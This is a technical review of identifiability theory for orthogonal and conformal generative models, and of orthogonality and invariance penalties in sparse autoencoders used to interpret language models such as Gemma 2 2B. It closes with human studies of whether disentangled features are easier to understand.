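Gresele and colleagues proved that the Darmois construction always gives a positive contrast if the measurements depend on one another. The same holds for alternative solutions made by rotating Gaussians, if the true generator is conformal and the rotation doesn't merely reorder the non-Gaussian factors. In 1,000 random mixtures of two factors, every Darmois solution they trained had a contrast clearly above zero. With five and seven factors, penalizing the contrast brought the learned factors closer to the true ones.

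These results rule out two well-known kinds of rival solution, but not every possible one. They also assume that the data has as many measurements as factors, which isn't true of images. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) extends the approach to data with more measurements than factors.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) gives a complete proof for conformal maps, which preserve all angles. A conformal map can stretch space by different amounts in different places, but at each point it must stretch equally in all directions. With three or more factors, the proof relies on Liouville's theorem that the only conformal maps from a space of that many dimensions to itself are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions (which turn the space inside out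 around a point). Two conformal generators for the same data can therefore differ only in these ways, and the independence of the factors rules out nearly all of them.

For orthogonal columns of any length, Buchholz and colleagues proved a weaker result. Any gradual change to a solution that is confined to the interior of the range of factor values either makes the columns non-orthogonal or changes the distribution of the data. This rules out the gradual changes that make it impossible to recover the true factors in general nonlinear ICA, but it does not rule out separate solutions that no gradual change can reach.

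Buchholz and colleagues also found exceptions in data whose distribution looks the same from every direction. For example, if points are spread evenly over a globe, their latitude and longitude are independent, neither is Gaussian, and their effects are orthogonal. Moving the north pole to Paris gives a new latitude and longitude with the same properties, even though the new latitude depends on both old coordinates. Buchholz and colleagues regarded such data as special cases and conjectured that the factors are typically identifiable.

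### The 2026 theorem

Simon and colleagues went further and allowed the factors to be statistically dependent. They argue that hair length and gender are separate concepts even though they are correlated, so independence is a poor definition of a concept. In their view, a concept is something that affects the data in its own direction. They proved that the factors are identifiable under three conditions:

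- **Orthogonal effects.** The columns of the generator's Jacobian are orthogonal everywhere.
- **No purely joint variation.** Any change in the directions of the effects already shows when the factors vary one at a time.
- **A condition on the factors' values.** Either the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or each factor has a bounded range and all combinations of values occur.

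The generator must also be invertible and very smooth, and each factor must still have its own effect when the others reach the ends of their ranges. This last requirement excludes the globe, because changing longitude has no effect at a pole.

Without the third condition, the factors could have any distribution, and the measurements themselves could serve as the factors. The identity map, which copies the factors into the data unchanged, has orthogonal columns, so it would be allowed and would fit every dataset perfectly without explaining anything. In the flute and cello example, the levels of the two frequency bands would count as the factors even if both instruments sounded in both bands. Requiring the factors to be independent rules out this solution when the measurements are dependent. As in linear ICA, at most one factor may be Gaussian.

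### A ball on a square field and on a round one

Without independence, the combinations that occur have to decide between rival descriptions. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a field. Its position can be given as (x, y), or as its distance r and angle θ from the centre. Here x and y are also measured from the centre. The columns for x and y are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those for r and θ are

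(cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ),

whose inner product is −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0. Both descriptions have orthogonal effects.

The table compares a square field with sides of length 2 and a round field with radius 1.

| | Square field | Round field |
|---|---|---|
| Values of y when x = 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Values of y when x = 0.8 | −1 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Values of r when θ = 0° | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
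| Values of r when θ = 45° | 0 to 1.41 | 0 to 1 |

On the square field, every x occurs with every y, but the largest distance depends on the angle. The third condition therefore favours x and y. On the round field, every distance occurs with every angle, but the range of y depends on x, so the condition favours distance and angle.

However, the theorem doesn't cover the whole round field. Changing the angle has no effect at the centre, and a full turn brings the ball back to where it started. No other pair of coordinates would work either, because the allowed values have to form a box, and a smooth invertible map can't flatten the box's four corners into a round boundary. The theorem does apply to the bend of a running track, with distance and angle as the factors, because the distance from the centre of the bend stays well above zero and the angle covers less than a full turn.

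Simon and colleagues also considered the case where the generator is conformal and the shape of the domain is known. For most shapes, the factors can then be recovered up to the rotations and reflections that leave the shape unchanged. A disc is an exception, because a conformal map can move its centre and still send the disc onto itself. For a crescent-shaped domain, they found two equally good solutions.

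### Why joint variation matters

Orthogonal effects and a square domain are still not enough to single out x and y. Two sets of lines can be painted on the square field so that they cross at right angles everywhere and are parallel to the field's sides along its edges, but tilt slightly in the interior. With x and y running from 0 to 1 again, the tilt could be 160x(1 − x)y(1 − y) degrees, which is 10 degrees at the centre and zero on every side. Numbering the lines in each set gives two new coordinates that aren't x and y. Their effects are orthogonal, and all combinations occur because each line of one set crosses every line of the other.

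The second condition excludes this case. A ball that starts at a corner and moves along either side meets no tilt. The tilt appears only when the ball moves away from both sides, so the variation is purely joint. Simon and colleagues argue that such an effect would belong to a group of factors but to no single one, which contradicts the idea of separate mechanisms.

Formally, the condition compares two models, so it rules out accepting both the straight and the tilted lines but doesn't determine which to reject. Simon and colleagues say that it is ultimately a condition on each model by itself. On that reading, the tilted lines fail because their directions vary only jointly at the corner, whereas the directions of x and y never vary. Still, the theorem relies heavily on this condition, which is harder to justify from everyday concepts than orthogonality is.

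The proof for dependent factors starts with two models that explain the same data. A smooth invertible map connects their boxes of factor values, sending sides to sides and corners to corners. On any side, one factor is constant, and the map has to match it with a single factor of the other model. At a corner, all the factors are matched, and the matching can't change along the edges that meet there. It also can't change when several factors move together, because there is no purely joint variation. The smoothness assumption extends the result from the corner to the whole box because, under it, a function's behaviour near one point determines the function everywhere. The two models can therefore differ only in the order and scale of their factors.

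For independent factors, the proof first converts each factor to its percentile. This leaves one possible rotation, which the limit on Gaussian factors removes.

### The experiments with 720 flows

Simon and colleagues tested whether normalising flows trained on the data alone could recover the factors. They created datasets with 3, 6 or 9 factors, which were either independent or dependent. The generator was either conformal or had orthogonal columns of unequal length. For each of these 12 settings, they trained 30 flows with C_IMA as a penalty and 30 without it, for a total of 720.

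The flows fitted the data about equally well with and without the penalty. Without it, they consistently failed to recover the factors, whereas flows with the penalty did much better and often came close to perfect recovery. The results were similar for independent and dependent factors, and the penalty also worked for generators that weren't conformal.

The table gives averages for six independent factors and adds two variational autoencoders. The β-TCVAE puts extra weight on making its latent variables independent.

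| | Flow, no penalty | Flow, orthogonality penalty | VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the true factors | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.14 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.33 ± 0.12 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.68 ± 0.17 |

The correlation of 0.71 is a poor score, because an equal mixture of two independent factors with the same variance has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The other two scores show the difference more clearly. The autoencoders score in between, which fits the earlier evidence that their independent noise favours orthogonal effects.

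With nine factors, recovery was less reliable. Some flows converged to solutions in which the space of factors folded onto itself, so the effects were nearly orthogonal in each small region but the overall shape was wrong. To prevent this, Simon and colleagues added a penalty on flows that send points near the boundary outside the expected domain, which requires some prior knowledge of that domain. They report that the method can succeed without this penalty but is then more likely to get stuck.

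The experiments support the practical value of the orthogonality penalty more directly than they support the theorem. C_IMA does not penalise purely joint variation, so the loss did not exclude solutions like the tilted lines. The flows usually avoided them anyway, which suggests that ordinary training favours simpler solutions, at least on these data. The conditions were also favourable. The researchers knew the number of factors, and in the dependent datasets typically a quarter of the points were spread evenly over all combinations of values, so no combination was very rare.

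### Do real concepts meet the conditions?

Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a concept, rather than as a fact to be checked in each dataset. This makes the theorem easier to defend but weakens what it implies for interpretation. A factor that meets the definition need not be one that people recognise, and familiar pairs of concepts, such as lamp brightness and skin tone, may not meet it.

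Other familiar concepts fail the smoothness conditions. A person either wears glasses or doesn't, so there is no continuous path between the two. The proof depends on the ends of each factor's range, but an object that can turn all the way round has no smallest or largest angle.

The requirement that all combinations occur is more plausible than independence, but it can fail too. Simon and colleagues note that high places are usually cold, but a heated room on a mountain is warm, so a combination of altitude and temperature can be possible even if a dataset doesn't contain it. They therefore apply the condition to what could occur, not to any finite sample. But a learning algorithm has only the sample. If the ball rarely reached the corners of the square field, the algorithm would have little evidence that the field wasn't round.

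The same condition makes the factors depend on how the data were collected. Suppose someone draws bars with every combination of centres between 10 and 20 and widths between 2 and 6. A left edge at 7 occurs only with a right edge at 13, although right edges range from 11 to 23. The edges therefore do not occur in all combinations, and the theorem identifies position and width as the factors. If someone combines every left edge between 0 and 10 with every right edge between 20 and 30, it identifies the edges instead. A person would probably find position and width just as natural for the second dataset as for the first.

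Orthogonality also depends on how the data are measured. If a camera recording the bar were twice as sensitive at the right-hand edge pixel, moving the bar would have the effect (−1, 2) and widening it would have the effect (1, 2). The inner product of these effects would be 3 instead of zero. Moving each edge separately would have the effects (−1, 0) and (0, 2), which are still orthogonal.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) develops several criteria that also don't require statistical independence, based on which measurements each factor affects. Under the strictest, no two factors affect the same measurement. Looser ones allow some overlap, for example when neither factor's set of affected measurements contains the other's. Matthes and colleagues prove that each criterion identifies the factors under suitable conditions, and they treat orthogonality as one member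 of a broader family. They also stress that mechanistic independence, unlike statistical independence, has no single definition.

Different criteria can select different factors. Moving or widening the bar affects the same two pixels, while shifting one edge affects only the pixel at that edge. The strictest criterion therefore selects the edges, even for the first set of bars, where the theorem of Simon and colleagues selects position and width.

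## Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders for language models

The theorems about recovering the true factors assume that the data have at least as many measurements as factors. This assumption probably fails for language models. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 2,304 numbers, but the texts it handles involve far more than 2,304 concepts.

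### More features than dimensions

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. It would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with a value of 1, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are both active with a value of 1, the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the two active features have half their correct values. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once and their directions are nearly orthogonal.

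The number of directions limits how close to orthogonal they can be. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting many points into fewer dimensions, to show that h directions can fit into d dimensions with every cosine between −ε and ε, where ε = √(20 ln h / d). For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, ε is 0.31. They found that the dictionaries of published sparse autoencoders often have cosines outside this range, and they consider such dictionaries unreliable. A shortage of dimensions therefore does not explain the overlap, but the overlap could still reflect real similarities between concepts.

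A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the activations x. It computes

h = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Dh + c,

where h is the list of features, the columns of D are the atoms, and σ sets most features to zero. The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(h),

where S measures how far h is from sparse. In the original design, S is the sum of the features. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the K largest features for each token. BatchTopK keeps K per token on average over a batch, so a complicated token can use more than a simple one.

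### Why sparsity rewards absorption and composition

Both the penalty and the limit on active features favour short descriptions, but the shortest description is not always the one a person would want. In *absorption*, a feature for a general concept stays inactive on some tokens it should cover because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. For example, a feature for "starts with E" might be active on every such word except "elephant".

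Suppose e is the direction for "starts with E", s is the direction for the meaning of "elephant", and the two are orthogonal and of length one. If we ignore the meaning of "eagle", its activation is e, and the activation for "elephant" is e + s. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| | Separate atoms | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| First atom | e | e |
| Second atom | s | (e + s)/√2 |
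| Features for "eagle" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Features for "elephant" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Sum of the features for "elephant" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine between the atoms | 0 | 0.71 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ whenever "elephant" occurs. It also helps a TopK autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty, by freeing one of the k active features to represent the rest of the token.

The last row shows why an orthogonality penalty might help. The absorbing atom contains part of e, so it overlaps with the other atom, and penalising that overlap favours the separate pair. The pair (e + s)/√2 and (e − s)/√2 is also orthogonal, so the penalty does not exclude it. But this pair needs two features for every E-word except "elephant", so sparsity rules it out as long as most E-words are not "elephant".

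*Composition* merges concepts that can vary separately. Suppose every token describes a square or circle that is red or blue, and the four properties have orthogonal directions. One dictionary has an atom for each property and needs two features per token. Another has atoms for "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", and needs one feature per token. Both have four atoms and reconstruct the data perfectly, so sparsity favours the second, although it has no feature for "red". An orthogonality penalty favours the first, because "red square" and "red circle" share a colour and so have a cosine of 0.5.

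These arguments depend on the underlying concepts being orthogonal, which, as with dogs and wolves, they need not be.

### The OrtSAE penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added an orthogonality penalty to a BatchTopK autoencoder. For each atom, the penalty takes the largest cosine with any other atom, squares it, and averages the results:

P = the mean over atoms i of (max over j ≠ i of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))².

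The penalty counts only each atom's nearest neighbour, so it concentrates on close pairs rather than on the small overlaps that are unavoidable when atoms are crowded. It also does not push opposite atoms apart, because their cosine is −1 and almost any other atom has a higher cosine with either of them.

Comparing every pair among 65,536 atoms would take about 4.3 billion cosines per training step. Korznikov and colleagues therefore divide the atoms at random into eight groups of 8,192 at each step and compare atoms only within a group, which takes about 540 million. The group size stays fixed as the dictionary grows, so the number of cosines grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than to its square. Any two atoms fall in the same group about once every eight steps, so the penalty still applies regularly to close pairs.

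Smaller groups take less compute but miss more neighbours. With 64 groups instead of four, the average cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Computing the penalty every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well as computing it every step. With eight groups, this version took 11% longer to train than BatchTopK, and with 64 it took 4% longer.

### OrtSAE against other designs

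The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 atoms and an average of 70 active features per token. Compared with BatchTopK, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%. Replacing the language model's activations with OrtSAE's reconstructions raised its prediction loss from 2.453 to 2.532, compared with 2.531 for BatchTopK.

The paper's summary also gives 9% more distinct features, which means that 9% of OrtSAE's atoms had a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK atom, not that OrtSAE had 9% more features. In the other direction, only 1.5% of BatchTopK's atoms had no match in OrtSAE. This shows that the penalty changed the dictionary, but not that the new atoms are meaningful, because a random direction would usually count as distinct too. Its largest cosine with 65,536 other random directions in this space would be only about 0.09.

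The next table gives the results from layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and the larger Llama 3 8B. The Matryoshka design, from Bussmann and colleagues, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Because the smallest dictionary must rebuild the activations with few atoms, it tends to learn general concepts, and the larger ones add detail.

| | ReLU | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
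| Gemma: variance explained | 0.784 | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Gemma: mean cosine with nearest atom | 0.549 | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Gemma: composition | 0.527 | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Gemma: absorption | 0.371 | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Gemma: removal of spurious cues | 0.144 | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |
| Llama: variance explained | 0.704 | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.762 |
| Llama: mean cosine with nearest atom | 0.517 | 0.327 | 0.149 | 0.107 |
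| Llama: composition | 0.413 | 0.461 | 0.323 | 0.316 |
| Llama: absorption | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Llama: removal of spurious cues | 0.060 | 0.103 | 0.191 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE had less than half the absorption of BatchTopK on both models and explained nearly as much variance. But Matryoshka had much less absorption than OrtSAE, even though its atoms overlapped more. Reducing overlap is therefore not the only way to reduce absorption, or the most effective one in this comparison. Matryoshka explained less variance, and it took 15% longer to train than BatchTopK. According to work that Korznikov and colleagues cite, it can also merge correlated concepts in its smaller dictionaries.

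The composition score is weaker evidence than the absorption score. To measure composition, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the atoms and calculated how well it could rebuild each atom from about four shared parts. A low score is supposed to mean that the atoms have no simpler components. But random directions would also be hard to rebuild from shared parts, so a penalty that makes the atoms' directions more random could lower the score without separating any concepts.

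The absorption and spurious-cue tests both depend on how the features behave. The absorption test checks for words on which the main feature for a concept, such as a word's first letter, fails to activate and a more specific feature supplies the information. The spurious-cue test removes features for an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier that predicts professions, and measures whether the classifier stops relying on it. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK on this second test but worse than Matryoshka. The three designs performed about equally on two other benchmark tasks: finding a concept with a few features, and changing one attribute of a city without affecting others.

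One BatchTopK atom was active only on the word "Queen". It was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for the general concept of titles and royalty, as we would expect if the BatchTopK atom had absorbed that concept. Another BatchTopK atom, for "jaw", split into OrtSAE atoms for the word itself, for mouths, and for the letters "aw". The researchers chose these examples from atoms that OrtSAE could reconstruct with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so the examples don't show how often such splits occur.

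### From overlap to spill-over

Miller and colleagues wanted orthogonal atoms for a different reason, to let a person edit one feature without affecting others. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, theirs, the sum of squared inner products, also pushes opposite atoms towards right angles.

Their bound on the side effects comes from a simplified linear model. Let z be the true features and Dz the activations, and suppose the model reads each feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's atom. The readings are then DᵀDz = Gz. If the atoms are orthogonal and have length one, G is the identity matrix I and the readings equal z.

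Now add an amount δ to feature j. The true features become z + δeⱼ, where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and the errors in the readings are

(G − I)(z + δeⱼ) = (G − I)z + δ(G − I)eⱼ.

The first part is the interference present before the edit. The second comes from the edit itself, which changes the reading of every other feature k by δ times the inner product of atoms j and k.

A matrix A converts the readings into scores for the possible next tokens, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Neither step can enlarge the errors by more than a fixed factor. Averaging over all N features that someone might edit gives

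mean squared error in the output ≤ ½‖A‖² [mean of ‖(G − I)z‖² + δ²(N − 1)C],

where C is the coherence of the dictionary and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector. If K randomly chosen features are active, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the bound becomes

½‖A‖²(N − 1)C(Kσ² + δ²).

Lower coherence therefore reduces both parts of the bound, although the Welch bound keeps coherence from reaching zero. In the experiments K was 20, so an edit as large as a typical activation (δ = σ) contributes only 1/21 of the bound, and interference among features that are already active contributes the rest.

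The bound is an upper limit on the error. In a simulation with 12 atoms in eight dimensions, the error fell as coherence fell but stayed well below the bound. The derivation also assumes that the model uses the same vector to write and read each feature. But a network can learn separate reading vectors, which can reduce spill-over even when the atoms are not orthogonal, as in the example of dogs and wolves.

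### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

To test the penalty on a language model, Miller and colleagues started with a trained TopK autoencoder with 65,536 atoms and trained it further on mathematical word problems, with a penalty weight of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. They then fixed the atoms, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and trained small additions to the language model so that the model could work with the reconstructed activations. The features therefore describe an adapted model in which all information passes through the dictionary, whereas OrtSAE's features describe the original model.

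The researchers found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men or boys. They put each name into each problem, switched off its feature wherever it occurred, and set the feature for one of the other 11 names to 200. This gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests. An ideal edit would change the name in the model's answer and leave the reasoning alone.

The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. The share of correct solutions did not change significantly. The old name almost always disappeared, but the researchers had chosen the value of 200 from a range where this happened at every penalty weight. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for aquariums. The model called the character "Aquaman" and still correctly calculated how many pages he wrote in a year.

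These percentages measure only whether an edit takes effect. To measure side effects, the researchers compared each edited answer with the original in two ways. *Text kept* is the share of the original answer's tokens that appear in the same order in the edited one, so higher is better. *Feature change* measures how much the pattern of active features differs between the two answers, so lower is better. The researchers repeated the test with five animals and five locations.

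| Penalty weight | Names: text kept | Names: feature change | Animals: text kept | Animals: feature change | Locations: text kept | Locations: feature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

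For names, the two weaker penalties reduced the overlap between atoms but gave worse scores on both measures than no penalty did. For animals, they gave better scores on both. The strongest penalty improved the scores for names, but only by about 0.01. The evidence that orthogonality makes edits more effective is therefore clearer than the evidence that it makes them more isolated.

The researchers trained only one autoencoder for each penalty weight, and their confidence intervals cover only the choice of test examples, so variation between training runs could explain some of the uneven pattern. A second experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B with 14,336 atoms, supports the main result. The new name again appeared more often as the penalty grew, and the two strongest penalties also removed the old name more reliably.

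The strongest penalty also left about a third fewer features in use on Gemma. Fewer active features are easier to keep apart, so some of the improvement may have come from losing features rather than separating them. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that changing a name does not affect the answer to a word problem. Editing a quantity used in the calculation would be a harder test of whether the other features stay intact.

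### Why related concepts may need to overlap

Both penalties apply to every pair of atoms, however their concepts are related. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent a specific concept roughly as a general one plus a detail. For example, the direction for "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus a direction orthogonal to it that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The directions that distinguish different breeds need not be orthogonal to one another.

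Suppose "dog" is (1, 0, 0), and the details for corgis, greyhounds and poodles are three directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the last two coordinates. Each detail is orthogonal to "dog", but any two details have a cosine of −0.5. Three directions in a plane cannot be mutually orthogonal, so the penalty of Miller and colleagues would push the details out of that plane. OrtSAE would not penalise this arrangement because the cosines are negative, but it would penalise details with a positive cosine.

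*From Flat to Hierarchical* calls such an arrangement *conditional orthogonality*. Each concept has a level in a hierarchy, and the inner product of two atoms must be zero only if their levels differ:

dᵢᵀdⱼ = 0 whenever level(i) ≠ level(j).

The paper's autoencoder uses *matching pursuit*, an older method that selects atoms one at a time, instead of enforcing this with a penalty. It finds the atom with the largest inner product with the activations, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats with what is left.

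For example, take the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation vector (3, 1). The inner products are 3 and 2.6, so an encoder that used them directly would make both features strongly active. Matching pursuit selects the first atom and subtracts (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1). The inner product of this remainder with the second atom is 0.8, so the second feature mainly measures the part of the activations that the first atom doesn't explain.

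After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the atom just selected, but not necessarily to earlier ones. For example, subtracting 0.8 times the second atom leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a nonzero inner product with the first atom. In practice, the researchers found that the remainders were often nearly orthogonal to all selected atoms.

They compared the method with others on artificial data with 20 known concepts: 11 general ones, three of which had three specific concepts each. The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed general concepts into specific ones. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but gave concepts at the same level negative overlaps that were not in the data. Matching pursuit recovered the relations both between levels and within a level when concepts at the same level overlapped little or moderately, but recovered neither accurately when they overlapped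 strongly.

On four image models, atoms in the matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more overall than atoms in standard autoencoders' dictionaries, but those selected for the same input overlapped less. This fits the earlier point that overlap matters only between features that are active together. The main experiments did not cover text-only language models, and the paper warns that the method may be less suited to concepts without a hierarchy.

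### Penalising only the general features

Restricting the penalty to general concepts is another way to let related concepts overlap. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built a two-level autoencoder. Each atom in the upper level, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for specific cases, such as breeds. The small autoencoder runs only if its upper atom is active, and it uses at most one of its own atoms.

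The orthogonality penalty applies only to the upper level, and it compares reading vectors with atoms, not atoms with each other. If rᵢ is the vector that reads feature i and dⱼ is the atom for feature j, the penalty pushes rᵢᵀdⱼ towards zero for every i ≠ j. When this product is zero, adding feature j to the activations doesn't change the reading of feature i. The separate reading vectors for "dog" and "wolf" would bring the penalty to zero without moving the atoms. The penalty therefore targets spill-over more directly than a penalty on the angles between atoms.

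The two-level design reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations more accurately than a standard autoencoder, with less absorption and fewer duplicate features across languages. When the researchers compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence with those for its French translation, an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16 appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

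These gains do not seem to come from the orthogonality penalty. Muchane and colleagues say they are unsure whether it makes features easier to combine, as intended. They trained small versions with and without it on the vectors that Gemma uses to score possible next tokens. Judging by examples, the features and their hierarchy were just as easy to interpret without the penalty. The researchers kept it because it reduced the number of atoms that were never active, whereas the strongest penalty in the name-swapping experiment increased that number.

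*Whitening* the vectors mattered much more, because the features were meaningful only if the researchers did this first. Whitening changes the coordinates so that the data have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. This changes the angles between directions, and therefore changes which dictionaries an orthogonality penalty favours, much as the camera's sensitivity did in the bar example.

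### Invariance under the model's own layers

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) proposed an invariance penalty for sparse autoencoders, but they don't use "invariance" in the sense of rotation invariance, where a feature keeps its value when the picture turns. They call a set of features invariant if a linear formula can predict the set's values at the next layer from its values at the current one. The values can change, as long as the set is *closed*, meaning that predicting them requires no feature outside it.

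Suppose the state of a model consists of two numbers, a and b, and each layer replaces a with 0.9a and b with 0.5b + a². The features a and b are not closed, because the next value of b depends on a², which is not a weighted sum of a and b. Adding a² as a third feature fixes this:

- the next value of a is 0.9a;
- the next value of b is 0.5b + a²;
- the next value of a² is 0.81a².

The three features now evolve according to a fixed matrix with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. In a language model, each layer also receives information from other tokens, which the method treats as an outside input.

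Different sets of features can fit the data equally well, and the eigenvalues of the matrix M solve part of this problem. Replacing the features with mixtures of themselves changes M to TMT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen proved that, under certain conditions, these eigenvalues are identifiable, with an estimation error that shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples. But because the eigenvalues are the same for every mixture, they can't be used to tell which set of features a person would understand.

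The usual loss for a sparse autoencoder doesn't involve the next layer at all. Dhor and Chen added the penalty

P = the mean of ‖h(x′) − Mh(x) − Bu‖²,

where x and x′ are the activations at one layer and the next, h computes the features, u is the input from other tokens, and training learns the matrices M and B. Features that are always zero satisfy this penalty perfectly, so it carries the same risk of collapse as an ordinary invariance penalty.

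The researchers tested it on GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder with 3,072 atoms and 32 active features per token. The table gives results for two penalty weights.

| | No penalty | Penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next layer's features | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Difference between eigenvalues from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Share of variance not explained | 0.222 | 0.255 |
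| Share of atoms in use | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The eigenvalues became 41% more consistent, but reconstruction got worse and fewer atoms stayed active. At a penalty weight of 10, only about 4% of atoms were still active. The features were also less consistent between training runs, so the penalty does not solve the instability that motivated it.

Another test weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders are especially far from closed. Before running the full comparison, Dhor and Chen predicted that sets of sparse autoencoder features would be furthest from closed, followed by random features and then features designed for the purpose. They required this order to hold clearly in at least 80% of 75 settings, but it did so in only 49%. The outcome depended on which features they selected from the dictionary. The most frequently active ones were about twice as far from closed as the designed features,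 while those with the highest variance were closer to closed than the designed features.

The directions associated with the eigenvalues were also less useful for explaining behaviour than principal components. In one test, GPT-2 had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Removing eight principal components from the activations at layer 9 reduced its preference for the correct name by 60%, while removing eight of the eigenvalue directions reduced it by 25%.

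## Whether the penalised features are easier to understand

Researchers measure the success of these penalties in four ways. Some check the geometry, such as whether two directions are at right angles or whether a feature keeps its value when a picture is rotated. Others check whether a model recovered known factors, or how well its features work in a task. Few ask people whether they understand the features.

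Features that succeed on one measure may fail on the next. The balance and volume features in the flute and cello example are orthogonal, but they do not recover the two instruments. A model can recover an object's exact position and still not help with a task that depends on the object's shape. A vision model's raw activations are often useful but not understandable.

### Matching a picture with sliders

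Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested generative models by having people operate them. In each question, a participant sees two pictures that the same model generated from different codes. The participant tries to make the first picture match the second by adjusting a control, usually a slider, for each latent variable. The screen shows how closely the two agree, and participants can skip a question after trying for 30 to 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected people to solve more questions when they understood what the controls did.

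The study compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a generator whose five latent variables were the true factors. It used two datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, the second of which contains curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line. For each dataset, 15 people hired through an online marketplace for paid tasks used all three models. The table shows their results alongside the models' DCI and MIG scores.

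| | DCI | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites: variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines: autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines: variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

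The disentangled models were clearly easier to use. The gap between the ordinary autoencoder and the true factors was statistically significant on both datasets, but the variational autoencoder's differences from the other two were only marginally significant. Even with the true factors, people failed to solve about a fifth of the questions.

Three other people thought aloud while they worked. One of them named all five true factors of dSprites during the first question. With the variational autoencoder, the same person was confused by two sliders that moved the object diagonally. Two diagonal movements can be orthogonal, just as a horizontal and a vertical one can, so an orthogonality penalty would not necessarily have prevented this.

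Ross and colleagues then used handwritten digits, which have no known list of true factors. They recruited 105 people, 15 for each of seven models. With five latent variables, people solved 38% of the questions for the ordinary autoencoder, 40% for the variational autoencoder and 62% for the β-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, came from a β-TCVAE trained with labels so that the digit's identity had its own control. In a separate think-aloud study, all ten participants found this model more comprehensible than the autoencoder, and several independently gave the same slider a label such as "rotate".

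These percentages probably understate how hard the worst models were to understand, because the digit study excluded anyone who solved no questions. For an autoencoder with ten latent variables, 42% of participants stayed in the results, compared with 88% for the labelled model of the same size.

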